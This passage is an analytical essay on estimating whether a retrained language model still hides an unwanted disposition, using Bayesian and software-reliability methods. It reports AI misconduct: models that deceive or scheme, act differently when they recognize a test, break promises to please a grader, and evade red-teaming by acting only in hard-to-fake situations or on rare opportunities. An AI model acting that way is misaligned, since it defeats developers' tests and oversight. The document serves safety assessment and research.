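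For a repaired model, the "law" is that the behavior never appears. Costa (2025), in *From Hume to Jaynes*, objects that the size of the lump of probability on the law is arbitrary and can't be inferred from the data, so Jeffreys only moved the problem elsewhere. That is a fair criticism of the figure of one half. But Zabell points out that leaving the lump out is not neutral either, because it amounts to certainty that the law is false. A developer has to choose some size for the lump, and choosing zero, as a smooth prior does, is unusually dogmatic because it means being certain before the first test that the fix failed.

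### Deriving the posterior

Jeffreys's remedy is a spike-and-slab prior. The height of the spike, *a*, is the assessor's credence before testing that the disposition is absent. The slab, *g*(*p*), describes how the assessor spreads belief over positive test rates if the disposition survives. For now, suppose that a surviving disposition always has a positive test rate.

If the disposition is absent, *n* clean tests are certain. If it survives with a test rate of *p*, they have a probability of (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The average of this probability over the slab is

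*M*(*n*) = ∫ (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> *g*(*p*) d*p*.

*M*(*n*) is the chance that a model with a surviving disposition passes all *n* tests. Bayes' rule then gives

probability of absence after *n* clean tests = *a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*) × *M*(*n*)).

The clean run multiplies the odds on absence by 1/*M*(*n*), which statisticians call the *Bayes factor*. Wrinch and Jeffreys also derived this odds form of Bayes' rule, according to *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015). A clean run is strong evidence of absence when surviving dispositions would nearly always fail the tests, so that *M*(*n*) is close to zero, and almost no evidence when they would nearly always pass, so that *M*(*n*) is close to 1.

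A single failure reduces the probability that the disposition is absent to zero, because a model without the disposition could not have produced that failure. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, expect some readers to find this fragile, but they regard it as an advantage. When a supposedly faultless product fails, engineers usually withdraw it and look for the fault.

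A spike also changes long-range forecasts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who repeatedly try to make a model answer harmful requests. The paper uses a smooth curve to describe how the success rate varies between requests. Under this curve, no request has a success rate of exactly zero, so the predicted share of requests on which the attacker succeeds approaches 100% as attempts increase. An appendix adds a spike for requests on which the attack can never work. If these make up a fraction π of all requests, the predicted share levels off at 1 − π. For a repaired model, the spike is a credence about that one model rather than a share of requests, but the calculation is the same.

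### How much the slab matters

With a uniform slab, *M*(*n*) is 1/(*n* + 1). 1,000 clean tests therefore multiply the odds that the disposition is absent by 1,001, which raises an assessor's probability of absence from 50% to 99.9%.

The uniform slab is only one way to represent complete ignorance about the rate, which has no unique definition, as Bertolino and Strigini (1996) point out in *Acceptance Criteria for Critical Software Based on Testability Estimates and Test Results*. It makes a rate between 0.1 and 0.2 as likely as one between 0.2 and 0.3. A *log-uniform* prior instead makes each factor of ten equally likely, so a rate between 0.01 and 0.1 is as likely as one between 0.1 and 1. Bertolino and Strigini consider this closer to how people usually reason about software. A log-uniform prior needs a lowest possible rate, since the factors of ten would otherwise go on forever.

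The table gives the probability of absence for an assessor who starts with half the prior on zero.

| Slab | After 1,000 clean tests | After 1,000,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 99.9% | 99.9999% |
| Log-uniform from 10<sup>−6</sup> to 1 | 69% | 98% |
| Log-uniform from 10<sup>−9</sup> to 1 | 61% | 77% |
| Log-uniform from 10<sup>−14</sup> to 1 | 57% | 64% |

The test results are the same in every row, so the probabilities differ only because different shares of surviving dispositions would have passed. Under the uniform slab, 99.9% of surviving dispositions have a rate above 1 in 1,000, and only about one in a thousand would pass 1,000 tests. The log-uniform slab from 10<sup>−9</sup> covers nine factors of ten, six of them below 1 in 1,000. Under this slab, about 64% of surviving dispositions would pass, so *M*(1,000) is 0.64 and the probability of absence is 1/(1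 + 0.64), or 61%.

The range of failure rates an assessor considers possible for a faulty program (the slab) can matter more than the initial probability that the program is correct (the spike). In one of Bertolino and Strigini's comparisons, an assessor starts with only a 10% credence that the program is correct but believes that any faulty program fails, on average, at least once in a million runs. After a million clean tests, this assessor is about 87% sure that the program is correct. An assessor who starts at 50% but allows failure rates as low as 10<sup>−14</sup> is only 64% sure after the same tests.

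Strigini and Povyakalo call the caution of the uniform slab "deceptive". The slab implies that a faulty program fails half the time on average, which looks very pessimistic before any tests. A program that bad would fail almost at once, so a few clean tests are enough to make the assessor confident that the program has no fault. The slab is especially hard to defend for a repaired model. The developer has usually trained it until the behavior stopped appearing, so a surviving disposition is unlikely to show up on half of all inputs.

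Wagenmakers and colleagues also consider slabs that put more weight on low failure rates. In one family, a parameter α sets the average rate at 1/(α + 1), and the Bayes factor for absence after *n* clean tests is *n*/α + 1. If the average rate is about 1 in 1,000, then 1,000 clean tests double the odds on absence, raising its probability from 50% to 67%. If the average is about 1 in 100,000, the same tests raise it to only 50.25%, as in the comparison between A and B. A clean run is informative when *n* is large compared with α, so an assessor needs some idea of how often a surviving disposition would appear before deciding how many tests to run.

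### What a rate of zero means

A language model that samples its words can give every possible answer some tiny probability, so even a model without the disposition might produce the behavior by chance once in a trillion answers. This hardly affects the calculation. If the rate for an absent disposition is 10<sup>−12</sup> instead of zero, the likelihood of a million clean tests is 0.999999 instead of 1. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest a similar step for software that assessors can only show to be "quasi-fault-free", replacing the spike at zero with one at a very low rate.

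The opposite problem is more serious, because something can happen even if its rate is zero. Wagenmakers and colleagues give the example of prime numbers. There are infinitely many primes, but their share of the whole numbers up to *N* shrinks toward zero as *N* grows. Similarly, a disposition can survive with a test rate of zero if its trigger never occurs in the test distribution. The formula for the posterior then has to distinguish a test rate of zero from the absence of the disposition, which a slab over positive rates cannot do.

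### An example with five types

An assessor can replace the slab with a short list of ways the disposition might survive. The credences and rates below are illustrative and do not describe any real model.

*Diffuse residue* is a weakened form of the old behavior that appears across all kinds of test inputs, on about 1 in 1,000 of them. An *uncommon trigger* produces the behavior on 1 in 10,000 test inputs, and a *very rare trigger* on 1 in 10 million. An evaluation-sensitive disposition never appears in tests, because the model always recognizes them. The tests are independent, and the grader catches every failure.

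| Type | Credence before testing | Test rate | Chance of 10,000 clean tests | Chance of 100,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 60% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Diffuse residue | 20% | 10<sup>−3</sup> | 0.000045 | practically 0 |
| Uncommon trigger | 10% | 10<sup>−4</sup> | 0.37 | 0.000045 |
| Very rare trigger | 7% | 10<sup>−7</sup> | 0.999 | 0.990 |
| Evaluation-sensitive | 3% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The assessor updates on 10,000 clean tests by multiplying each starting credence by the chance in the fourth column, then dividing each product by their sum, 0.737. The credence that the disposition is absent becomes 0.60/0.737, or 81.4%.

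| | Before testing | After 10,000 clean tests | After 100,000 clean tests | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 60% | 81.4% | 85.8% | 95.2% |
| Diffuse residue | 20% | 0.001% | practically 0 | 0 |
| Uncommon trigger | 10% | 5.0% | 0.0006% | 0 |
| Very rare trigger | 7% | 9.5% | 9.9% | 0 |
| Evaluation-sensitive | 3% | 4.1% | 4.3% | 4.8% |
| **Some surviving disposition** | **40%** | **18.6%** | **14.2%** | **4.8%** |
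| **Expected test rate, per million inputs** | **210** | **5** | **0.01** | **0** |

Diffuse residue would have caused about ten failures in the first 10,000 tests, so seeing none practically rules it out. An uncommon trigger would have caused one failure on average and had a 37% chance of causing none, so its probability only halves. Ruling it out to the same degree takes 100,000 tests without a failure.

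The credence in a very rare trigger rises from 7% to 9.5% and then to 9.9%. The clean tests slightly favor absence over a very rare trigger, but they count much more heavily against diffuse residue and an uncommon trigger, so a very rare trigger gains some of the credence those two lose. It would take about 10 million clean tests to lower this credence much. The likelihood under a very rare trigger would then be 0.37, and the credence in some surviving disposition would be about 8.5%. A service with a million conversations a day handles that many inputs in ten days, so a behavior too rare to appear in testing can still occur after release, as *PosteriorBench* (2026) warns.

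For the evaluation-sensitive disposition, the likelihood is exactly 1, the same as for absence. The assessor began by thinking absence 20 times as likely, and still thinks so after any number of clean tests. Once the tests have ruled out everything else, the credence in an evaluation-sensitive disposition is

0.03/(0.60 + 0.03) = 4.8%.

This limit depends only on the starting credences. If the assessor had started with 57% on absence and 6% on an evaluation-sensitive disposition, the limit would be 9.5%. No number of these tests would show which starting credences were better, so the assessor needs other grounds for choosing them.

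Broad described a similar limit in 1918. If the non-white counters in a bag have collected in a pocket, someone can draw many white ones and be badly misled. He also considered a bag with a rigid partition that the hand cannot get past. Suppose 100 of the bag's 1,100 counters are behind the partition, and someone draws the other 1,000 and finds them all white. If those 1,000 were a fair sample, the probability that the whole bag was white would be 91%. By Broad's calculation for an unfair sample, it is about 1%, because the draws give no information about the 100 hidden counters and he treats every mixture of those as equally likely. That is too pessimistic for a repaired model, since a fix that works in tests often works outside them too. The five-type example allows for this by assigning a large separate credence to the disposition being absent.

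The last two rows of the second table fall at very different rates. After 10,000 clean tests, the expected test rate has fallen by a factor of about 42, while the credence in some surviving disposition has only roughly halved. After 100,000, the expected rate is about 1 in 100 million, about 20,000 times lower than at the start, but the credence is still 14.2%. The expected rate is an average to which each type contributes in proportion to its own test rate. Diffuse residue accounted for 200 of the original 210 failures per million, so ruling it out removes nearly all of the expected rate but only half of the credence in survival. The evaluation-sensitive disposition adds nothing to the expected test rate, however often it would act in real use.

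Clean tests also change what a surviving disposition would probably be like. Before testing, dispositions that have a very rare trigger or are sensitive to evaluation made up a quarter of the probability of survival. Their share rises to 73% after 10,000 clean tests and to nearly all of it after 100,000. A developer who keeps running the same kind of test is therefore looking for dispositions that earlier tests already made unlikely.

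### Testability

Software engineers have a name for the property that makes clean tests informative. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, define *testability* as the probability that a test reveals a problem if the program has a fault. It depends on the program, on how the tester chooses the inputs and on how well the checker recognizes errors. If the testability is τ and the credence in a fault-free program starts at *a*, then after *n* clean tests it is

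*a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − τ)<sup>*n*</sup>).

This is the spike-and-slab formula with all of the slab's probability at a single rate. It shows that clean tests support the fault's absence only if a surviving fault would probably have appeared by now, which requires *n* to be large compared with 1/τ.

The software researcher Jeffrey Voas and his co-authors had used a minimum failure rate for faulty programs to calculate a classical confidence level that a program is fault-free. Bertolino and Strigini show that this level can be far from the probability that the program is fault-free. Suppose 200 of 10,000 programs are perfect, and a faulty program has a 5% chance of passing a series of tests. All 200 perfect programs pass, and so do about 490 of the 9,800 faulty ones. The confidence level is 95%, but only 200 of the 690 programs that passed, or 29%, are perfect.

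Voas and his co-authors also recommended writing software so that any faults would cause more failures and be easier to find. Bertolino and Strigini object that such software is more dangerous if a fault gets through. The next table shows both effects for a program judged 10% likely to be fault-free before it passed 1,000 tests without a failure, assuming that the tests match real use and the checker catches every failure.

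| Testability | Probability of no fault after 1,000 clean tests | Expected failures per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10.1% | 9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10.9% | 89 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 23% | 768 |
| 1 in 100 | 99.96% | 4 |

At a testability of 1 in 10,000 or less, the tests hardly change the credence. Nine in ten such programs still have a fault, and most of them would pass the tests anyway. At 1 in 100, the tests would almost certainly have exposed a fault. The most harmful faults fall between these cases because they are rare enough to escape 1,000 tests but common enough to cause many failures afterwards. Bertolino and Strigini prove that the worst testability in this example is between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. They recommend making faults easier to detect without making failures more common, for instance by checking the program's internal state as well as its output, which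 raises what is often called detection power.

Repairs tend to lower testability because testers usually find and remove the faults that cause the most failures first, so the remaining faults are on average harder to find with the same tests. Bertolino and Strigini suggest changing the test inputs as debugging goes on, to raise testability again. A developer who retrains a model on the failures a test set exposed and then reruns similar tests should expect the same decline. A clean run after retraining is therefore weaker evidence that the disposition is gone than its length suggests.

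### Can anyone show that a fault would be visible?

The most convenient assumption for an assessor is a lower bound on testability. In the five-type example, suppose the assessor claims that any surviving disposition would appear on at least 1 in 10,000 test inputs. This rules out the very rare trigger and the evaluation-sensitive disposition. Once the remaining credences are rescaled to add up to 100%, the probability of absence is 67% before testing, 94% after 10,000 clean tests and 99.999% after 100,000. Without the lower bound, it was 85.8% after the same 100,000 tests, so the extra confidence comes entirely from the assessor's claim.

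In their paper on acceptance criteria, Bertolino and Strigini call such a lower bound a very strong statement, because a rate with zero prior probability keeps zero probability whatever the evidence. Strigini and Povyakalo argue that assessors usually cannot demonstrate any lower bound, because they would have to show that a very unlikely event that nobody has observed is impossible. Clean tests can't show this, since a fault with a failure rate below the proposed bound would probably have produced the same clean run. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore prefer conservative Bayesian inference, which needs no lower bound.

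*Bayesian inference in high-dimensional models* (2021) describes a milder version of the assumption, *non-local priors*, in which the slab has very little probability close to zero but does not exclude low rates completely. An assessor with such a prior can still learn that a rate is tiny, given enough data. But the assessor needs a reason to think tiny rates unlikely, and for a disposition that has survived retraining, the tests the model has already passed do not provide one.

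Testers sometimes try to measure testability by planting simple faults in a program and counting how many their tests find. Bertolino and Strigini think this is reasonable for small procedures but unreliable for complex software, because the planted faults may be much easier to find than the real ones. Many failures of large systems come from subtle mismatches between modules, which are hard to imitate. Two faults can also hide each other and together cause far fewer failures than either would alone. A developer could plant known dispositions in copies of a model and count how many the tests catch, but the result would apply to the original only if its hidden dispositions resembled the planted ones.

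The structure of a program sometimes makes it easier to estimate a useful lower bound on a faulty program's failure rate. Bertolino and Strigini give the example of a variable that the programmer forgot to set. The program's behavior then depends on whatever the machine's memory happens to contain, so the fault may cause a failure only in some extremely rare state. A compiler that forbids such variables removes this possibility. Language models have no comparable safeguard. Any part of a long conversation can affect the next answer, and a trigger can be any phrase or combination of circumstances. To claim a lower bound for model B, its developer would have to show that no phrase as rare as the actual trigger could set off the behavior, which is false because the actual trigger does so.

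## Where the starting probability comes from

In the five-type example, the assessor started with 60% credence that the disposition was absent and 3% that it was sensitive to evaluation. Those two figures alone set a limit that no number of clean tests could change. An assessor of a real model needs a reason to choose one pair of figures over another. The record of similar models and research on which dispositions training tends to produce can both help justify the choice, but neither gives a precise number.

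### A share of models and a credence about one

Littlewood and Rushby treated a program as a random draw from all the programs that its development process could have produced. In *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, Zhao (2016) points out that engineers had used "probability of perfection" to mean both the share of perfect programs in that population and an assessor's confidence that a single program is perfect. The share is an unknown quantity, like the bias of a coin, so an assessor can be 90% confident that it is above one half. For a single program, the probability only expresses the assessor's confidence, so Zhao thinks it makes no sense to attach a second level of confidence to it.

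If an assessor knows nothing that sets a model apart from others made in the same way, their credence that it has the disposition should be the average of the possible shares of such models that have it, weighted by plausibility. For example, if a developer thinks a type of retraining leaves the disposition in either 10% or 50% of models, and finds both equally plausible, their credence that a new model retrained this way still has it is 30%. Zhao suggests using evidence about a population in this way to form a prior for one member, which tests of that member can then update.

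The assessor usually knows of something that sets the model apart, or suspects that something does. Littlewood and Rushby warn that engineers often have little idea how much a method improves software on average, and generally no idea how much it improved a particular system, which can be very different from the average. Zhao therefore expects someone writing rules for all future systems to need the share, and a regulator deciding about one product to need the credence.

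The share also depends on which population the assessor has in mind. According to Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, the most convincing case is a product line made by the same team with the same methods under similar deadlines, so the products differ only by chance. A wider population, such as all software of a certain size written to a certain standard, offers more examples but probably hides systematic differences between them.

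For a repaired model, the narrowest useful population is copies of the same original model, retrained on the same data with different random seeds. A developer can make many of these fairly cheaply, but they all share whatever the original training left behind. A hundred copies therefore show how much the results of the fix vary, but they count as only one example of the original training. The widest population might be every chat model whose developer tried to train it to stop writing insecure code, but those models differ in nearly everything else.

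### What a record of clean models can show

Zhao and colleagues work out how far a good track record should reassure an assessor. In their simplest version, a share θ of products is perfect and every other product fails at the same rate π. The probability that *k* products all pass *n* tests each is

[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − π)<sup>*n*</sup>]<sup>*k*</sup>.

The assessor starts out 95% confident that at least 90% of products are perfect and 90% confident that at least 99% are. The calculation uses the most pessimistic prior that fits those two beliefs.

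| Earlier products, all clean | Tests on each | Failure rate of a flawed product | Remaining doubt that at least 90% are perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.1% |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.1% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.05% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 1 in a million | 4.8% |
| 50 | 1,000,000 | 1 in a million | 0.29% |

Testing ten products a hundred times as much makes no visible difference, because 10,000 tests had already exposed nearly every flaw that causes a failure once in 1,000 uses. Adding forty more products helps a great deal. Zhao and colleagues doubt that a company building safety systems would ever have fifty similar products. AI developers are worse off, since a large training run is expensive and they change the data and methods from one model to the next.

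The fourth row shows another difficulty, which is that testers can see whether a program handled each input correctly, but nobody can see whether a past program was perfect, only that it ran for a long time without failing. If flaws show up once in a million uses, 10,000 clean tests on each of 50 products hardly reduce the doubt. The same is true of earlier language models. A failure can prove that a model had the disposition, but a model that had it can be retired without ever failing because nobody typed the trigger.

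A good record can even be a bad sign. In their more general model, Zhao and colleagues make no assumption about how often flawed products fail. They write *R* for the probability that a product is flawed and still passes its *n* tests, so the probability that *k* products all pass is (θ + *R*)<sup>*k*</sup>. A clean record is evidence that θ + *R* is high, but it doesn't show how much of that sum is θ and how much is *R*.

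Suppose a developer thinks a retraining method is equally likely to work in either of two ways. It may remove the disposition from 90% of models and leave it detectable by the tests in the other 10%, or it may remove it from 60% and hide it from the tests in the other 40%. The developer's credence that the next retrained model will be free of the disposition is then 75%. Now suppose ten retrained models pass every test. This result had a 35% probability if the method leaves failures detectable, and was certain if it hides them. The credence that the method hides dispositions therefore rises from 50% to 74%, and the credence that the next model will be free of one falls from 75% to 68%.

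Zhao and colleagues found the same effect when they gave an assessor only very limited prior beliefs. In one case, ten clean products raised doubt about the process from 5% to 5.7%. They call the result counter-intuitive and remove it by requiring the assessor to state more prior beliefs, including a firm upper limit on *R*. For retraining, that limit is hard to set because the assessor is worried that the fix may hide the behavior from tests.

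Zhao and colleagues note that one product used in many places can also serve as a set of examples. A model with thousands of business customers would provide many. But years of use without failures at other companies support a weaker conclusion, that the next customer's conversations probably won't trigger the disposition.

### Published estimates for scheming

Track records are least useful for dispositions that stay inactive during tests, so people have mostly argued from theory to set a prior for them. Much of the argument is about *scheming*, in which a model behaves well during training and testing in order to gain power later.

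In 2023, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25%, meaning the probability that a model would perform well in training in substantial part as a way of getting power for itself or other AIs. The estimate applies to a model that makes and carries out plans in pursuit of goals, understands that it is an AI in training, and is somewhat more capable than humans. Its developer trains it in the ordinary way, first to predict text and then with human feedback on varied, lengthy real-world tasks. He also assumed that AI development would still look broadly as it did in 2023 and that nobody would have tools that can reliably read a model's motives from its internal workings.

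Performing well in training may be a good way to gain power, since a model that performs badly gets retrained or replaced. If so, a very wide range of goals would give a model reason to perform well, from proving theorems forever to keeping itself running. The goals that produce good performance without scheming are much more specific, so training might seem more likely to produce a model that schemes.

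Carlsmith also gives reasons to think scheming is less likely. The strategy may fail because training could keep changing a model's goals however well it performs, so the model that eventually gained power would no longer have the earlier model's goals. A schemer must also work out from a distant goal that it should score well now, and keep looking for a safe moment to stop cooperating. This extra reasoning could hurt its performance, which training selects for. And until a model understands that it is in training, any goal that makes it give up immediate reward for a later benefit puts it at a disadvantage.

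Critics of the second step object that the number of goals that would motivate scheming is weak evidence about how often training produces one, because training does not pick evenly from everything that fits the data. Far more settings of a large neural network's weights fit the training data and fail on new inputs than fit the data and succeed, yet trained networks usually do well on new inputs. Carlsmith accepts part of this and says that counting arguments go wrong when they neglect how strongly training selects. The uniform slab has much the same problem, since treating every failure rate as equally likely seems cautious but is a strong assumption. The criticism removes one reason for a high estimate, but a low estimate would need evidence about what training does select.

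In *How will we update about scheming?* (January 2025), Greenblatt also estimated a probability of about 25% for the first AIs capable of replacing top human experts, and explained how later observations should change that estimate. How well a model can plan without writing anything down is worth watching, because a model that has to write out its plans can hardly hide them from a developer who reads its reasoning.

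Neither estimate is a prior for an ordinary repaired model, because both concern a single motive, the pursuit of power, in systems more capable than those that existed when Carlsmith and Greenblatt made their estimates. Model B, which writes insecure code when its input contains a certain phrase, isn't pursuing power and needs no concept of a test. A schemer might never write insecure code if doing so wouldn't help it. An assessor of a very capable model can use the 25% as a rough guide to how likely informed people have thought one kind of evaluation-sensitive disposition to be. The figure gives almost no guidance for a weaker model or for a disposition with an accidental trigger.

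### Whether a search could bring the estimate down

A high prior would matter less if a test could overturn it. In *behavioral red-teaming*, a developer searches hard before release for inputs that make the model do something very bad. In Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence*, Buck Shlegeris thinks this search could well provide strong evidence that a model is scheming, but doubts it could provide strong evidence that a model isn't scheming.

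In the argument's example, a developer wants to block 95% of scheming models and at most 10% of the rest. If the prior probability of scheming is 20%, a figure chosen only as an example, the chance that a model is a schemer and gets released is 20% × 5%, or 1%. A harmless model passes this check 90% of the time and a schemer 5% of the time, so a pass has a Bayes factor of 18, or roughly 20, against scheming. Shlegeris guesses that red-teaming might achieve a factor of 2 and that a factor of 10 would be hard to reach.

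| Bayes factor from passing | Probability of scheming, starting from 20% |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 9 | 2.7% |
| 18 | 1.4% |

The middle row describes a method that gives the right answer 90% of the time, which is still not accurate enough. If harmless models always passed, a factor of 2 would mean the search catches half of all schemers.

A schemer could escape such a search in at least two ways. It could act only in situations that a tester would find very hard to fake, such as a session a million words long that contains research papers and software from after the model's release. Or it could act on a small, arbitrary fraction of its opportunities. Redwood Research assumes that a developer can run about a thousandth as many test inputs as the model will receive in use, so a model that will receive a billion inputs faces a million tests. If it acts on one input in 100 million, the tests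 have a 1% chance of catching it, and it will act about ten times after release. This second strategy doesn't require the model to tell tests from real use, but it fails if the model gets only a few chances to do serious harm, because it then can't let most of them pass.

The results of a harder search are difficult to interpret, because almost any current model will do something bad if an optimizer looks long enough for an input that causes it. A bad result may show only that the model is easy to confuse. To rule that out, the developer would need to know how much bad behavior the same search would find in a similar model that wasn't scheming, and there is no such model to compare.

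Some researchers are more hopeful, because the first schemers will probably not be the most capable ones. Weak schemers may give themselves away, and Redwood Research also allows for this possibility. If they behave well instead, developers can use them to develop better tests and methods of reading a model's internals, then apply the results to the next generation. A later model would then have to pass, on its first attempt, a test for scheming that another model had spent a long time designing.

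This is a good reason to expect the Bayes factor to improve with time. It also means that an assessor who thinks weak schemers would probably have revealed themselves should lower the estimate for each generation that shows no warning signs. But OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for hidden misalignment, found behavior consistent with scheming in controlled tests of several leading models. These results don't prove scheming, since models with other motives can behave in the same way, but they do mean that nobody can now use a lack of warning signs to argue for a low prior.

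### What training favors

Experiments on training can partly replace the counting. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks, a *grader* scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. A model can score well because it has the goals its developer intended or because it predicts what the grader will reward and does that. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer intended.

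In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are swapped. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. A model that ignores graders should act much the same after reading either set, except where it follows OpenAI's leadership. Telling the model in the prompt what the grader wanted would have worked badly, because a capable model may not believe it or may take it for a test.

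They ran this on saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, without safety training.

| Stage of training | Promises broken, grader said to reward finishing | Promises broken, grader said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The model's tendency to side with the grader also rose during training across 14 coding evaluations, while its preference between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on its tests raised the average shift toward the grader's supposed wishes from 33 to 86 percentage points.

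The late copy's 9% matters as much as its 87% for the prior. An evaluator who saw only the 9% would think the model fairly honest, but its honesty depended on what it believed about its grader. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against a bad behavior may only teach such a model what graders punish in particular settings. That training would then be the kind of fix that raises *R*, because the model would pass its tests but might return to the old behavior where it expects no grader.

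This is a reason to move some credence from absence to evaluation-sensitive dispositions, especially for models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, but it doesn't establish how much. The percentages measure how one model's behavior changed with its beliefs, not what share of models have a disposition. Safety training might also have changed these percentages. A reward-seeker may also keep behaving well in real use if it believes someone is monitoring it. Højmark and colleagues count such a monitor as a grader and treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that can vary across kinds of input.

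Reward-seeking is also broader than scheming, since it includes models that want approval for its own sake as well as models that want it as a means to something else. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several related motives are at least about as plausible, and that their risks differ. An assessor who gives all the weight to one motive will probably misjudge the likely triggers.

Researchers have also begun to ask why training would favor such traits. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. To see why, suppose a developer spreads 10,000 rounds of training evenly over 10 kinds of task.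 A trick that works on only one kind can earn reward in 1,000 rounds, while the habit of asking what the grader wants can earn it in all 10,000. With 100 kinds of task, the trick can earn reward in only 100 rounds, while the habit can still earn it in every round.

The toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to the same hypothesis. Even if reward-seeking reasoning is very rare at the start, enough variety in the training makes it dominate by the end. The rarer it is at first, the more variety this takes. Plotting the variety needed against the starting probability gives close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

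A developer who finds that a fix worked only on familiar prompts will usually repeat it with more varied ones. That should reduce the credence in narrow triggers like model B's phrase, because more of them will turn up in training. If the prediction is right, it also increases the relative weight on dispositions that depend on whether a grader is present. The total credence in a surviving disposition may still fall, but a larger share of it would be on dispositions that ordinary tests can't detect.

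### Models that recognize tests

A model can have an evaluation-sensitive disposition only if it can recognize an evaluation. When models were bad at this, an assessor had good reason to give such a disposition a very low starting probability, but that reason is disappearing. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models recognizing evaluations. One model chose the user's preference over the grader's, explaining that graders would reward this choice. Another called a stated grader preference a trap. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user's way. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so they show that such recognition happens but not how often. They also describe leading models as increasingly aware of their own situation, which should make such recognition more common.

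A model that can recognize tests won't necessarily misbehave outside them. An honest model may remark that a scenario looks artificial and still act as it otherwise would have. The credence in an evaluation-sensitive disposition is the probability that the model can recognize tests, multiplied by the probability that, if it can, its behavior depends on whether it thinks it is being tested. Suppose an assessor puts the second probability at 5%. If the first rises from 20% to 90%, the credence rises from 1% to 4.5%. Better recognition can't raise it above 5%; only evidence about motives, such as the o3 experiment, could.

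How reliably the model recognizes tests also affects how much evidence the tests provide. In the five-type example, the model always recognized them, but a real model will sometimes mistake a test for real use. Suppose a disposition acts on 1% of the inputs that the model takes to be real, and the developer runs 10,000 tests.

| Share of tests the model recognizes | Tests it takes to be real | Chance that the disposition appears at least once |
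|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | over 99.99% |
| 99% | 100 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 10% |

A clean run is very strong evidence in the first row and almost no evidence in the last, although the developer did the same work in both. If models recognize tests more often, an assessor should therefore give clean runs less weight, even if the prior doesn't change.

### When assessors start from different figures

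None of this evidence determines a single prior, and people with different interests will interpret it differently. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a company and its regulator argue about the separate figures behind a claim instead of the claim itself. In their example, the two sides want to know whether at least 90% of a process's products are perfect, after 50 of them have clean records. The company starts with 5% doubt and the regulator with 10%. They must also set an upper limit on *R*, the share of products that are flawed and pass anyway.

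If the company says 0.95% and the regulator says 0.98%, their final doubts are 0.05% and 0.12%. If they instead say 0.91% and 9.8%, with the example's other figures unchanged, the company's final doubt is still 0.05%, but the regulator's is 11%, slightly higher than before the evidence came in.

For a repaired model, the corresponding figure is the starting probability of dispositions that the tests can't detect. Suppose a developer gives the evaluation-sensitive type the 3% from the five-type example. A regulator who expects the model to be capable of scheming gives it 25% and scales the other types down in proportion. After enough clean tests to rule out the other surviving dispositions, the developer puts the probability that a disposition survived at 4.8%, and the regulator puts it at 35%.

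## How a known failure and its repair change the estimate

The developer and the regulator in that example disagree about the prior, but both know that the model failed and that someone then changed it. If an assessor treats the repaired model as a new one, they ignore the failure, which is evidence about how well the developer builds and checks its models. Treating the repaired model as the old one with a single fault removed assumes that the repair did exactly what the developer intended.

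### How long to test again after a failure

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) addresses a problem that arose in discussions about a nuclear reactor whose main protection system ran on software. The reactor's operator had a simulator that produced realistic shutdown demands, and offered to show with 99% confidence that the system failed on fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them. If the system failed during the test, the regulator would require engineers to remove the fault before testing again.

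One proposal was to repeat the original test from the start. This ignored the failure, though it seemed cautious because it gave the repaired system no credit for the demands it had handled before failing. If the test is repeated after every failure, a system that fails on exactly 1 in 1,000 demands will eventually pass even if nobody fixes it, because it has a 1% chance of passing on each attempt.

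Littlewood and Wright carry the whole record forward instead. They start from a uniform prior on the failure rate *p*. The likelihood of *r* failures in *N* demands is proportional to *p*<sup>*r*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*N*−*r*</sup>, and with a uniform prior the posterior has the same shape. Statisticians call it a Beta distribution with parameters *r* + 1 and *N* − *r* + 1. The probability it gives to rates above a target *p*<sub>0</sub> equals the chance of seeing *r* or fewer failures in *N* + 1 demands if the rate were exactly *p*<sub>0</sub>. For 99% credence that the target is met, that chance can be at most 1%. With no failures, this is the earlier condition for a clean run, applied to *N* + 1 tests, so a target of 1 in 1,000 gives *N* = 4,602, one fewer than the classical calculation. With one failure, the condition needs another term for the outcomes with exactly one failure:

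(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>*N*+1</sup> + (*N* + 1) × *p*<sub>0</sub> × (1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>*N*</sup> ≤ 0.01.

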